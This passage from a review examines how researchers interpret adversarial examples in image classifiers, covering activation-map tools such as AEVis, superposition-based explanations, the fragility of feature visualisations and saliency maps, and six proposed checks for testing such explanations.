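Liu and colleagues built a tool called AEVis that looks for the smallest set of activation maps that preserves the network's prediction. They call these maps and the connections between them a datapath. For a set S, the tool minimises

(p(x) − p(x; S))² + λ·|S|²

where p(x) is the normal prediction for image x, p(x; S) is the prediction when only the maps in S contribute, |S| is the number of maps, and λ sets the penalty for keeping more of them.

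A layer with 256 channels has 2²⁵⁶ possible subsets of channels, too many to try. The tool therefore works on one layer at a time and gives each channel a weight between 0 and 1. It estimates a channel's contribution by multiplying its responses by the gradient of the prediction with respect to them. Suppose the ball channel has a response of 10 and a gradient of 0.01, while the head channel has a response of 4 and a gradient of 0.2. Their contributions are 0.1 and 0.8, so the tool ranks the head channel first. The estimate is accurate for small changes in the responses, but it may be inaccurate for a change as large as removing a whole channel.

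An image can have more than one datapath. In a longer paper also titled *Analyzing the Noise Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, largely the same team (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2020) trained a six-layer CNN on CIFAR-10 and found two almost equally good datapaths for one picture of a deer. Each contained a different channel that detects deer's heads. Choosing arbitrarily between such datapaths would exaggerate the difference between two images when their datapaths are compared.

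Their new version optimises the weights directly and adds a penalty when a datapath differs from those already extracted. This makes the comparison steadier, but some of the overlap between an attacked panda image and a real monkey image comes from the penalty.

### The panda that became a monkey

Both versions of AEVis explain why ResNet-101 labelled an attacked photograph of a panda's head "guenon", a kind of monkey. The team took 1,000 photographs from a 2017 adversarial-attack competition and attacked each with the winning entrants' method, an untargeted form of repeated FGSM in which each step keeps some momentum from the last. ResNet-101's accuracy fell from 96.3% to 0.9%. An expert from the winning group then chose the panda photograph to examine.

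For the 2018 analysis, he added ten more panda images that the network labelled as guenons after they were attacked. AEVis compared the clean and attacked groups at each layer using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of responses are proportional and 0 when they have no pattern in common. The similarity was close to 1 in the lowest layers, dropped sharply at a later layer and then kept falling towards 0. Liu and colleagues call the layer with the sharp drop the diverging point.

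At that layer, the channel that lost the most activity detected black patches resembling a panda's ear. In the next layer, a channel for panda faces had also lost its response. These losses explain why the network no longer recognised a panda, but not why it predicted a monkey. To explain the monkey, the expert examined a monkey-face channel that responded strongly to the top right corner of the attacked photograph. He noticed a dark strip there between two lighter ones, as on a guenon's face.

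But the strip is in the clean photograph too, so it can't explain why the network classifies the panda as a monkey only after the attack. Cao and colleagues noticed this when the same expert returned to the picture with the new version, which compares the datapaths of the clean panda, the attacked panda and a real guenon. The attacked panda's datapath gradually moves away from the clean panda's and towards the guenon's, joining it at the merging point.

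He worked backwards from the merging point. He marked the active region of one map, and AEVis ranked the earlier channels by how much they contributed to that region. This led him from a channel for monkeys to one for monkey faces, and then to one for animals' eyes. In the attacked photograph, the eye channel responded to a small spot in the top right corner that looked like an eye and seemed to come from the perturbation. Together with the dark strip, which could be mistaken for a nose, the spot looked roughly like a monkey's face.

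Tracing the missing ear in the same way led to a channel that detects boundaries between black and white. It responded to the ear's outline in the clean image but not in the attacked one. Cao and colleagues call this the root cause of the network's failure to recognise the panda.

This need not contradict the limit on how much a small perturbation can change a first-layer edge filter's response, because the boundary channel may be several layers higher. In the 2018 analysis, the lowest layers hardly changed.

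"Root cause" is a strong term for what the expert found. He did not restore the boundary channel's clean responses to see whether the label "panda" returned. Some channel always contributes most, even when it contributes little. In Rathi and Yu's patching experiment on another network, the most important filter accounted for only about a fifth of the attack's effect.

### How typical is the panda?

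The expert's other example was a cannon that ResNet-101 labelled "racket" with a probability of 0.997. A channel for cannon wheels had stopped responding, and he traced this to an earlier channel that no longer responded to the wheel shafts. He suspected that the perturbation had blurred the edges of the shafts. Channels for nets and for the throat of a racket had become more active. The streaks on the ground look a little like a net, and the gun mount looks a little like a racket's throat.

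In the 2018 study, a second expert gave the attacked panda image to VGG-16, which the attack had not targeted. VGG-16 labelled it "beagle", with a probability of only 0.46. The datapaths had no clear merging point, so he had to choose a layer from experience. In that layer, a channel for beagles' black noses responded to the panda's black ear. Another network had failed to detect the same ear, so an explanation of this kind applies to one network and not to the picture in general.

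Cao and colleagues also counted how often attacked images diverge from their own class and then merge with the wrong one. At each layer, they subtracted the distance between the attacked and wrong-class datapaths from the distance between the attacked and clean ones. They counted an image if this difference rose at each of the last eight layers and ended at its maximum.

In a test on ten images from each of 100 classes, 4.2% passed when compared with the most similar image of the wrong class, against 1.1% with an earlier extraction method. Among pandas alone, the share was 6.1%. To pass, an image's nine values had to rise at every step, which would happen only once in 362,880 tries if their order were random. The pattern is therefore probably real, but few images show the tidy sequence seen in the panda case.

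The choice of examples also limits what they can show. The expert selected images that a detector could not clearly classify as attacked or clean. Both experts had helped to set the requirements for AEVis, so their approval is not an independent test with users.

### Drawing an image as a line through the layers

Cantareira, Mello and Paulovich (2021), in *Explainable Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks Using Activation Profiles*, looked for the layer at which an attacked image's activations diverge from those of its clean version. They used UMAP, which, like t-SNE, is designed to place similar items close together, to reduce each image's activations at each layer to a single number. An extra constraint keeps groups of images in roughly the same position from one layer to the next. Each image is then drawn as a line across a row of vertical axes, one per layer, with the lines of other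 images behind it for comparison.

Their first network was a small CNN for handwritten digits with four convolutional layers. They attacked 2,000 training images with 100 steps of PGD, which reduced accuracy to 1.6%. They then followed a 0 that the network labelled 9 after the attack. The two lines stayed fairly close up to the second layer and separated before the third. By the fourth, the attacked digit lay among the 9s.

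The maps match the lines. In the second layer, only one of the eight channels had a clearly different peak, but in the third, many of the 16 did. Channels that respond to curves on the lower left had weakened, and channels that respond to vertical strokes on the right had strengthened. Both changes would make a 0 more like a 9.

Cantareira and colleagues also compared each channel's change with the average difference between real 0s and real 9s. Only four channels in the third layer followed the class difference in the way they were looking for. Several others changed just as noticeably but seemed to play no part in telling 0 from 9. The researchers warn that the channels that change most need not be responsible for the label.

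Their second network, MobileNet V2, is a compact ImageNet classifier with 157 layers. It identified a giant panda with 93% confidence, but after 200 steps of PGD it labelled the picture "kelpie", a breed of dog, with 99% confidence. The lines separated late, between the 14th and 15th of the network's repeated blocks. Within the 15th block, the researchers picked out four channels that changed a lot and responded strongly. Two responded more strongly to the clean image and two to the attacked one.

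Both attacks had a budget of 0.3. That allows changes of up to 76 brightness steps, almost ten times the usual limit, if pixel values run from 0 to 1, or 38 steps if they run from −1 to 1. A weaker attack might not produce such a clear split.

Reducing a layer to one number can also make the split appear later on the plot than it occurs in the network. If two images differ in a way that the number doesn't capture, their lines stay together. A late split is therefore compatible with Siddiqui and Breuel's finding that activations can differ from the first block. The researchers who made the plot describe a sudden split in all their experiments, but they present only these two images in detail. They also did not intervene in the network or test the tool with users.

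### Neurons just before the decision

*Visual Analytics of Neuron Vulnerability to Adversarial Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) examines only the last convolutional layer, which avoids having to search for a layer. It uses "neuron" to mean a whole channel. In the networks studied, only pooling and a weighted sum come between these neurons and the logits, so each neuron adds exactly its pooled response times its weight for a class to that class's logit. If an attack lowers a neuron's pooled response from 2.0 to 0.4 and the weight is 1.5, the neuron's contribution to the logit falls by 2.4.

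Their system ranks neurons in two ways. In the first, it uses these contributions to find the neurons whose typical values differ most between the right class and the wrong one. In the second, it copies one small square of the attacked image into the clean image, records how far the probabilities of the two classes move, and repeats this across the image. It then marks the squares with the greatest effect and ranks neurons by how much their most active region overlaps those squares.

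The researchers used seven steps of PGD at 8/255. On CIFAR-10, they attacked the 8,200 test images that a ResNet-18 had classified correctly, and every attack succeeded. On Places365, which contains photographs of 365 kinds of scene, a wider ResNet-18 classified 19,745 of 36,500 images correctly, and the attack fooled it on 12,298 of those.

Li and colleagues' clearest cases come from the scenes. Under attack, the network mislabelled many boxing rings as martial arts gyms. The neuron that responded to the ropes around the ring contributed much less after the attack, while the one that responded to the people inside it contributed much more. The researchers conclude that the attack hides the ropes, which distinguish boxing rings, and amplifies the people, who could be in either place.

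In another photograph, of an aircraft's cockpit, the attack raised the probability of "airplane cabin" from 0.000 to 0.693. The most vulnerable squares lay around the windows and the instrument panel. A single neuron responded mainly to the instruments in the clean image but mainly to the window in the attacked one, and cabins have windows but no instrument panels.

When an attack made the network classify a CIFAR-10 image of a plane as a car, a neuron that responded to planes' wheels became inactive, and a neuron that responded to cars' wheels became active at the same place. The reverse happened when an attack made the network classify a car as a plane. Wheel information still reached the last layer, but through a neuron that counted towards the wrong class.

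A single number per map is not enough because it doesn't show where a neuron is active. In a cat that the network labelled "dog", one neuron contributed about as much after the attack as before, but its active region moved from the cat's face to its feet. In dogs mislabelled as cats, the same neuron's region moved from the feet to the face. After the attack, another 35 neurons with similar regions also responded to the cat's feet but not its face.

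The reversals and additional photographs make these cases stronger evidence than a single picture would be. However, the additional photographs are not a random sample, because the system chooses those that excite the neuron most or that the network is most confident about. The analysis also covers only the last layer, so it does not show where in the network the change began.

Copying squares into the clean image is an intervention that tests which parts of the perturbation are enough to shift the probabilities, but it doesn't test whether the classification depends on the ropes. To test that, the researchers could have covered the ropes in clean photographs, or restored the rope neuron's response in attacked ones and counted how often the label returned.

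Two outside experts in adversarial machine learning each spent about 90 minutes with the system. They liked it, and one suggested pasting a car's wheels onto a plane to see how this affects the network's output, which would have directly tested the wheel explanation. But Li and colleagues guided both experts through the prepared cases, so the sessions show only that the explanations seemed plausible to them. They don't show whether experts could use the system to find the cause of an unfamiliar error.

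### Raising one class and lowering the other

In most of these cases, one feature disappears and another appears. *Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression* (2019) measures the two effects separately. It divides the attacked image into a grid and removes the perturbation from one region at a time. Suppression is how much the right class's logit then rises, and promotion is how much the wrong class's logit falls. The method sets negative values to zero.

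Suppose an attacked panda has logits of 4 for "panda" and 9 for "ostrich".

| Perturbation removed from | Panda logit | Ostrich logit | Suppression | Promotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 4 | 9 | – | – |
| The ear | 7 | 8 | 3 | 1 |
| The sky | 4.5 | 6 | 0.5 | 3 |

At the ear, the perturbation mostly removes evidence for the panda, while in the sky it mostly adds evidence for an ostrich. The paper calls these effects suppression and promotion, and uses the logarithm of the ratio between them to sort regions into those dominated by suppression, those dominated by promotion, and those where the two are balanced.

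This reverses Li and colleagues' test, so it measures whether part of the perturbation is necessary instead of whether it is sufficient.

The experiments tested four attacks, including repeated FGSM and the Carlini & Wagner attack, on another ResNet-101 and an Inception V3, both trained on ImageNet. With repeated FGSM, which changes every pixel, the size of the perturbation in a region correlated only weakly with its effect. The correlation was stronger for attacks that concentrate their changes on fewer pixels. A picture of the perturbation alone can therefore mislead, because the most heavily altered regions aren't always those that change the label.

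The experimenters related the regions to the picture's content using class activation maps, which are heatmaps of the places that contribute most to a chosen class. Suppression tended to occur where the clean image had its strongest evidence for the right class, and promotion where the attacked image had its strongest evidence for the wrong one. These were different parts of the picture in a photograph of a Japanese spaniel that the network labelled "bullfrog". The balance between the two effects also varied. An attack that changed the label from beetle to ambulance worked mainly by suppression, while one that changed it from howler monkey to paper towel worked mainly by promotion.

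They then tested this reading by allowing changes only in the region that matters most for the right class. The attack needed a much larger perturbation. Evidently, the attacker needed access to the places where evidence for the wrong class could grow, as well as a way to hide the original object. In another test, they dropped the changes in the least sensitive regions and found attacks that altered far fewer pixels without making the perturbation stronger.

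The paper also reports which channels are most sensitive to attack. The experimenters ran untargeted PGD on ResNet-152, using images in which people had marked colours, textures, parts and objects pixel by pixel. They counted a channel as interpretable if its active region overlapped well with one of the marked concepts. The most sensitive channels were more interpretable than randomly chosen ones, especially in the deeper layers. Attacks apparently disturb channels that people can name, not just those that look like noise. But this correlation doesn't show that the attack exploits the named concept.

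### Turning a visual impression into a detector

An attacked network seems to respond to more of the picture. Amirian, Schwenker and Stadelmann (2022), in *Trace and Detect Adversarial Attacks on CNNs using Feature Response Maps*, turned this impression into a measurement and applied it to thousands of images. They used guided backpropagation, a gradient method, to trace the activations of VGG-19's last convolutional layer back to the pixels, producing a picture of the areas behind the strongest responses. These areas tended to be compact for clean images and were broader for attacked ones.

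They measured the spread by averaging the entropy of every 3 × 3 patch in the resulting picture. In its usual form, entropy is zero if all nine pixels have the same grey level and log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits, if they all differ. The detector flags an image when the average exceeds a threshold. It leaves the classifier unchanged, so accuracy on clean images stays the same.

The table shows the results on ImageNet photographs, with the threshold set so that 1% of clean images trigger a false alarm.

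| Attack | Images | Attacks detected |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 50,014 | 95.4% |
| Single-step gradient attack | 50,014 | 92.2% |
| One-pixel attack | 50,014 | 91.7% |
| DeepFool (seeks the nearest decision boundary) | 47,858 | 93.6% |
| Boundary attack | 4,013 | 93.4% |

This is much broader evidence than a few selected pictures. It supports the claim that attacks make VGG-19's feature responses more complex, but it doesn't show that this added complexity causes the wrong label. Amirian and colleagues suggest that the network errs because its focus has moved away from the right region. But the entropy measures how varied the response is, not where it lies, so it wouldn't detect a response that moved from a panda to the sky without spreading.

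They also suggest that the detector works best on attacks that change the network's confidence most. The figures only partly support this, since DeepFool changed confidence less than the Boundary attack did but was slightly easier to detect.

None of the five attacks is designed to keep the entropy low, so the detection rates do not apply to an adaptive attack that is. Even against these attacks, a 1% false-alarm rate could be a problem in practice. If one image in 1,000 is an attack, 100,000 images would produce about 1,000 false alarms and at most 95 correct alarms.

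### What recurs from case to case

The table compares how many examples each explanation rests on and how the researchers checked it.

| Study | Examples behind the explanation | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | A panda (with ten others) and a cannon | Opinions of two experts who helped to plan the tool |
| Cao and colleagues | The same panda and cannon | Opinion of one of those experts, and a count of how often datapaths diverge and merge |
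| Cantareira and colleagues | A handwritten 0 and a panda | Comparison with average class differences, for the digit only |
| Li and colleagues | Five pairs of classes, with further photographs for each | Squares of the attacked image copied into the clean one |
| *Activation Promotion and Suppression* | Individual photographs, with correlations over larger sets | Perturbation removed by region, and attacks confined to chosen regions |
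| Amirian and colleagues | Photographs from ImageNet | Detection rates on thousands of images |

The most consistent finding is that evidence for the right class falls while evidence for the wrong one rises. For example, an ear disappears and an eye appears, or people replace ropes. The experiments that confined attacks to one region also support this, and their results don't depend on how anyone interprets the maps. However, the search method itself makes this pattern likely, because anyone who sorts 512 channels by how much they changed will find some that lost activity and some that gained it, even if the attack failed. Running the same search on failed attacks, or on random noise of the same size, as Renkhoff and colleagues did for heatmaps, would show how much of the pattern is specific to successful attacks.

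The new feature often appears on something that already resembles it, such as the panda's ear that activated a channel for dogs' noses. Perhaps attacks strengthen weak evidence already in the photograph, which would take less change than creating new evidence. But the experts knew the wrong label when they looked for the resemblance, and most pictures contain some dark strip or round patch that would fit that label. A fairer test would be to show people the active region and ask them to pick the network's wrong label from several alternatives.

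ResNet-101, MobileNet V2 and the small digit network all responded similarly to clean and attacked images in their early layers and very differently in later ones. This agrees with the linear probes, which usually predict the right class until the last few layers.

The detailed causal chains have much less support. The chains from a lost black-and-white boundary to a missing ear, and from an eye-like spot to a monkey's face, each come from one photograph. One of the experts who worked with Liu and colleagues expected the network to fail on different attacked images for different, subtle reasons. If so, even a correct explanation of the panda error would be little help in understanding the next one.

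## How far can such pictures be trusted?

The explanation based on the panda's missing ear holds only if the software draws activation maps accurately and the channel someone named "ear" really detects ears, and neither can be safely assumed.

### What a plot can hide

Scaling each channel's brightness separately can make a weak change look as large as a strong one. Suppose an attack raises one channel's peak response from 0.01 to 0.02 and another's from 1 to 2. The table shows how bright each peak would look, from 0 (black) to 255 (white).

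| Peak response, clean to attacked | Each channel scaled to its own maximum | Both channels on one scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 to 0.02 | 128 to 255 | 1 to 3 |
| 1 to 2 | 128 to 255 | 128 to 255 |

A shared scale shows that one change is a hundred times as large as the other, but it can also mislead. As with whole layers, multiplying the weak channel's responses by 100 and compensating in the next layer would leave the output unchanged, but the channel's peak would then rise from 1 to 2, just like the other channel's. Comparing each change with how much the channel normally varies between photographs helps. A rise of 0.01 is large for a channel that usually varies by 0.005 and negligible for one that varies by 0.5.

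Scaling the clean and attacked maps separately causes further problems. If every response in a channel doubles, the two maps look the same. If the clean map peaks at 0.5 and the attack adds a single spot with a value of 5, everything else in the attacked map becomes ten times darker, and the channel seems to have stopped responding to the object.

A figure that shows only a few channels can leave out most of an attack's effect. Suppose a layer has 512 channels, and the evidence for "panda" leads the evidence for the attacker's class by 4. The attack changes 12 channels by 0.2 each and the other 500 by 0.02 each, and each change reduces the lead by half the size of that change. The 12 channels reduce the lead by 1.2 and the other 500 reduce it by 5, so it falls to −2.2 and the label is wrong. A figure showing the 12 most changed channels would include only 19% of the effect. Restoring those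 12 would leave the label wrong, with a lead of −1.0, while restoring the other 500 would correct it, with a lead of +2.8.

Picking the most changed channels also makes random changes look meaningful. If 512 changes were normally distributed noise, the largest rise would typically be about three standard deviations. A rise that large would be striking in a channel chosen beforehand, but it is expected in the channel that rose most out of 512. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) draws a parallel with psychology, where questionable research practices produced many false positives. Psychologists responded by registering their plans in advance and correcting for multiple comparisons.

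### Three features in two channels

Even an accurate plot shows only channels, which may not match the network's features one to one. In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap and interfere.

For example, a layer with two channels might represent ears by the direction (1, 0), stripes by (0.5, 0.87) and spots by (0.5, −0.87). The directions for stripes and spots are each at 60 degrees to the one for ears. A unit in the next layer reads the ear feature by projecting the activations onto the ear direction. If the image contains ears with strength a and stripes with strength b, the reading is

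a + b · cos 60° = a + 0.5b

Stripes with a strength of 0.4 therefore raise the ear reading by 0.2, even if there is no ear.

The unit can suppress this error with a bias of −0.3 and a rectifier, which together set any reading below 0.3 to zero. But if stripes and spots both have a strength of 0.4, the activations are (0.4, 0), the same as for an ear of strength 0.4, so no later layer can distinguish the two cases. Stripes and spots may rarely occur together in photographs, so the overlap does little harm until an attacker combines them.

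Real layers have many more features, and small overlaps can add up. If 100 features each have a cosine of 0.1 with the ear direction, raising each by 0.05 raises the ear reading by 0.5.

### Do attacks exploit the overlap?

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that this interference is a major cause of adversarial examples and may be the main one. Their toy network compresses 100 input features into 20 hidden units and then tries to reconstruct them. It uses superposition when most features are absent from most inputs, because overlaps then seldom matter. Gorton and Lewis trained 30 such networks, varying the share of inputs that contained each feature from 100% to 10%. They attacked each network with a single gradient step, 10% as long as the average input.

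Toy networks with more superposition were more vulnerable, apart from a dip in vulnerability where features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions. This result is harder to interpret because changing how often features occur also changes the test data. Adversarial training provides a partial check, since it changed the amount of superposition while the data stayed the same. It made the networks more robust and reduced the number of features per hidden unit.

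Gorton and Lewis could not change superposition directly in a real network, so for ResNet-18 they tested only whether adversarial training reduces it. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a long list. At a given number of features, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of more robust networks more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis interpret as a sign of less superposition. They could think of no other explanation, but one possibility is that a robust network's activations vary along fewer directions, which would make them easier to reconstruct whatever the angles between features.

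They also counted how many autoencoder features were active, using 100,000 images for each condition.

| Part of ResNet-18 | Clean | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 36 | 46 | 40 |
| First stage | 33 | 42 | 42 |
| Second stage | 62 | 68 | 76 |
| Third stage | 73 | 75 | 101 |
| Fourth stage | 126 | 128 | 351 |

A plotting bug, since corrected, exaggerated these differences in an early version of the graph. The jump in feature count under PGD in the fourth stage agrees with other evidence that attacks on the label change the last layers most. It is weaker evidence for superposition, because an autoencoder may need more features to describe any activations unlike its training data. Counting the features used under random noise of the same size would help distinguish the two explanations.

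In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) make the more modest argument that superposition is enough to create adversarial examples but isn't necessary for them. They studied the last step of a classifier, where each class has a direction and its logit is the projection of the activations onto that direction. In their toy task, each class has its own inputs, and the right answer is the class whose inputs have the largest sum. They could therefore recalculate the right answer after every attack and check that the network had really made an error.

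When the network had to fit six classes into two dimensions, PGD's perturbations closely matched those predicted from the overlaps between class directions (cosine similarity 0.97). With 90 classes in 30 dimensions, the similarity was still 0.92. But the toy network is linear, so the predicted perturbation is just the gradient of the difference between two logits, which PGD would largely follow with or without superposition. The match is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. The control is more convincing. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it made the class directions perpendicular, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples at any budget tested.

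Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer just before the output, and attacked them with a perturbation budget of 2/255. An attack that turned a truck into a car also lowered the evidence for "horse" and raised it for "ship". For each successful attack, they compared such side effects on uninvolved classes with those predicted from the overlaps.

| Dimensions for the ten classes | Clean accuracy | Correlation between predicted and actual side effects |
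|---|---|---|
| 2 | 58.7% | 0.89 |
| 3 | 79.0% | 0.81 |
| 5 | 87.4% | 0.59 |
| 10 | 89.3% | 0.16 |

Without a strong penalty on large weights, the prediction is good only when the layer is unusually narrow, which also lowers accuracy. Adding the penalty to a network without a narrow layer reduced the number of dimensions it effectively used from 29 to 6 and raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79. Overlap is also unavoidable in some standard classifiers, such as ResNet-18, which computes 1,000 ImageNet logits from 512 numbers.

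Neither study shows how much of a real network's vulnerability comes from superposition. The transformer experiments also cover only the final layer, so they can't show whether edge features interfere in the early layers.

### What this means for single channels

If features overlap, each channel's activation map mixes several of them. In the three-feature example, a rise in the first channel could come from ears, stripes, spots or a combination. Equal rises in stripes and spots leave the second channel's map unchanged. A name such as "ear channel" describes what usually activates a channel in photographs. Under attack, the channel may respond to a combination of features that photographs rarely contain.

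A channel that is easy to name may also matter less than it seems. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) describe an earlier experiment in which they trained networks with a penalty on units that respond mainly to certain classes. The networks could largely do without such units, and reducing this selectivity sometimes improved their accuracy. An ear or wheel channel differs from a unit that prefers one class, but the experiment shows that a unit's striking response doesn't prove that the network needs that unit.

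### Feature visualisations that mislead

Researchers often name a unit based on its feature visualisation. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed that this image can be unrelated to what the unit responds to in photographs. They altered InceptionV1 so that one unit responded to feathers in photographs while its feature visualisation showed a donut.

The trick relies on a small added classifier that distinguishes photographs from synthesised images with 99.49% accuracy. The altered unit copies the response of an existing feather unit when the input is a photograph, and that of a donut unit when the input is synthesised. Feature visualisation starts from random noise and never produces an image that the added classifier classifies as a photograph, so the optimisation always maximises the donut unit's response. Altering the whole last layer this way reduced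 ImageNet accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

A second method, which needs no classifier, relies on the fact that synthesised images usually excite a unit far more than any photograph does. Geirhos and colleagues added units to a ResNet-50 that stay inactive at the levels photographs reach and respond only above them. All 512 units in one layer then had nearly identical visualisations, and the network's accuracy did not change.

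These networks were deliberately altered, so the researchers also tested an unaltered InceptionV1. They synthesised images for its output classes and compared the network's responses to these images with its responses to photographs. On their scale, 1 is the typical similarity between responses to two photographs of the same class, and 0 is the similarity for photographs of different classes. In the first two-thirds of the layers, a class's visualisation scored close to 0 against photographs of that class. In other words, the responses to a synthesised cat and a photographed cat were about as dissimilar as the responses to photographs of a cat and a pizza. The similarity rose in the last third. The test used only visualisations of output classes, so it doesn't show how visualisations of hidden channels would score.

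A unit's visualisations also don't determine how it responds to other images. Two units could have identical visualisations, both reaching their maximum of 1 on one synthesised image and their minimum of 0 on another, yet respond to a photograph of a panda with 0.9 and 0.1. Geirhos and colleagues prove that, for neural networks in general, no method of predicting a unit's responses from its two extremes can guarantee a smaller worst-case error than always guessing the middle of the range. A particular trained network may be more predictable than this, but the visualisations alone can't establish that.

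Researchers can instead look at the photographs that excite a channel most, but the selection depends on where they set the cut-off, as Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*. When strong responses are rare, most of the selected photographs lie just above the cut-off, so a small change in it can replace many of them and seem to change what the channel detects.

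Zhou and colleagues propose weighting each natural image in proportion to exp(βs), where s is the feature's response and β sets how strongly high responses count, and then sampling examples with an image generator. In a simple simulation, at the highest response level tested, a small shift in the target response changed the selection by 0.035 with a cut-off and by 0.019 with weights, on a scale from 0 to 1. In practice, the examples would also depend on how well the generator imitates photographs.

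### Do the pictures help people to predict?

If a picture explains what excites a unit, people who see it should be able to predict how the unit will respond to a change in an image. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021) with 323 online participants and two experts, the study's lead researchers.

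Each question concerned one unit of InceptionV1. Participants outside the control group first saw nine reference images that strongly excited the unit. Depending on the group, these were synthesised images, photographs or a mixture. All participants then saw two copies of a new photograph, each with a plain square covering a different part, and had to choose the copy that excited the unit more. The main comparison had 50 online participants in each group.

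Guessing would score 50%. The control group scored 60%, and participants with feature visualisations scored about 67%. Those who saw photographs or other kinds of reference image also scored 66% to 67%. Always choosing the copy in which the main object was less hidden would have scored about 63% without any knowledge of the unit. The experts scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the online participants, so carelessness doesn't explain the low scores.

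The square may have been too crude to isolate the part that mattered, and some units were much easier than others. Still, the visualisations added only about seven percentage points and were no better than ordinary photographs.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found a flaw in a different test that several earlier studies had used. People see some images that excite a unit strongly and others that excite it weakly, then choose which of two new images excites it more. Colin and colleagues replaced the strongly exciting images with moderately exciting ones that gave almost no information. Still, 62 participants scored 60.0% on units from a ResNet-50, and 46 participants scored 53.6% on units from a vision transformer. Participants could apparently rule out an answer by working out what the unit does not detect. Zimmermann and colleagues' control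 group provides a baseline for this kind of guessing in their own test.

Colin and colleagues designed two tasks that participants could not solve by eliminating wrong options. Participants saw a synthesised image, nine photographs that strongly activated a feature, and heatmaps showing where it was active. In the first task, they clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph. In the second, they described the feature in their own words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The features came from sparse autoencoders, which reduces the problem of several features overlapping in one channel. The analysis covers about 13,400 answers from 377 participants.

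The table gives the scores for two vision transformers trained on labelled images and four general-purpose ones. A score of 50 in the clicking task is chance level. Agreement measures how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature were, with 1 meaning identical.

| Network | Clicking score | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S (labelled images) | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
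| ViT-B (labelled images) | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

People can evidently learn something from these pictures, but they were most confident about DINOv2, the network with the lowest clicking score and the least agreement. Feeling that one has understood a picture is therefore a poor guide to whether the explanation is right.

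The clicking scores aren't comparable with Zimmermann and colleagues' percentages, because the features, pictures and tasks were different. Both studies used unattacked photographs, and neither tested whether pictures help people explain why an attack succeeded.

### Heatmaps that change while the label stays the same

Many explanations of a classifier's decision use a saliency map, a heatmap of the pixels that matter most to the predicted class. The simplest version shows the size of the gradient of the class score with respect to each pixel.

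Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, searched for small perturbations that change a saliency map without changing the classifier's label. They tested three kinds of saliency map on 512 ImageNet photographs that SqueezeNet, a compact CNN, classified correctly. At a perturbation size of 8/255, the attacks moved the highlighted areas far from the object, while the label stayed the same and the confidence hardly changed. In one photograph, the highlight moved from a trailer truck to a cloud above the truck.

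Random noise also changed the maps. When Ghorbani and colleagues randomly brightened or darkened every pixel by 8/255, on average fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels stayed in the top 1,000, but the overall shape of the map changed much less than under a deliberate attack.

A saliency map can change completely even when the image barely changes and the class score stays the same. Suppose an image has two pixels and the class score is the larger of their values. At (0.51, 0.50), only the first pixel affects the score, so the saliency map is (1, 0). At (0.50, 0.51), only the second does, so the map is (0, 1). Each pixel has changed by less than three brightness steps, and the score is still 0.51.

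Ghorbani and colleagues stress that the maps are not wrong, since each correctly shows the gradient at its own image, and the gradient changes between the two. But a moved highlight does not necessarily explain a changed label. If the highlight can move that far while the label stays the same, a comparison of clean and attacked heatmaps needs a control, such as the random noise that Renkhoff and colleagues used.

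Saliency maps can also give the false impression that a network relies on edges. Leavitt and Morcos describe experiments by Adebayo and colleagues, who replaced a network's trained weights with random ones. Many saliency methods still produced nearly the same maps, which often resembled the output of an ordinary edge detector. A sharp outline of a panda in such a map may therefore come from the photograph rather than from anything the network has learned.

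### From a picture to evidence

The pictures can still be useful. Leavitt and Morcos argue that researchers need intuition to find good questions but must then test the answers. Geirhos and colleagues likewise recommend feature visualisation for exploring a network but not for confirming a claim about it.

According to *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026), a testable explanation of a failure needs a stable causal unit, predictable effects when someone intervenes on that unit, and clear criteria for success or failure. A stable unit may be the hardest of these to find for adversarial examples. In Rathi and Yu's patching experiments, the most important filter usually changed from one photograph to the next.

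Take the claim that a network mislabelled a panda because the perturbation silenced its ear channel. Six checks would turn the picture behind it into evidence:

1. Use a shared scale, and report how large the change is compared with the channel's normal variation between photographs.
2. Compare the attack with random noise of equal size. Shuffling the perturbation's pixels keeps the size of the changes but destroys their pattern. If the ear channel loses just as much under the shuffled version and the network still recognises the panda, the lost response doesn't explain the error.
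3. Test many images, chosen at random. One success is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with an explanation that holds for only 5% of images. Twenty successes out of 20 would raise that lower limit to 86%.
4. State the prediction beforehand. It should name the channel, the expected change and the result that would count against the claim. For example, restoring the ear channel should return the label "panda" in at least half of 200 attacked photographs.
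5. Intervene on the channel. Restore its clean response in the attacked run, insert its attacked response into the clean run, and do the same with randomly chosen channels that are equally active. Restoring the whole layer would not test the claim, because that can correct the label wherever the error began.
6. Aim an attack at the layer in the picture. Search for a perturbation that changes the label while keeping the ear channel's response close to its clean value, for instance by adding a penalty for any difference between the two. If the search succeeds within the same budget, silencing the ear channel isn't necessary to fool the network. If it fails, the ear explanation becomes more plausible, provided the attack is strong enough to find such perturbations where they exist.
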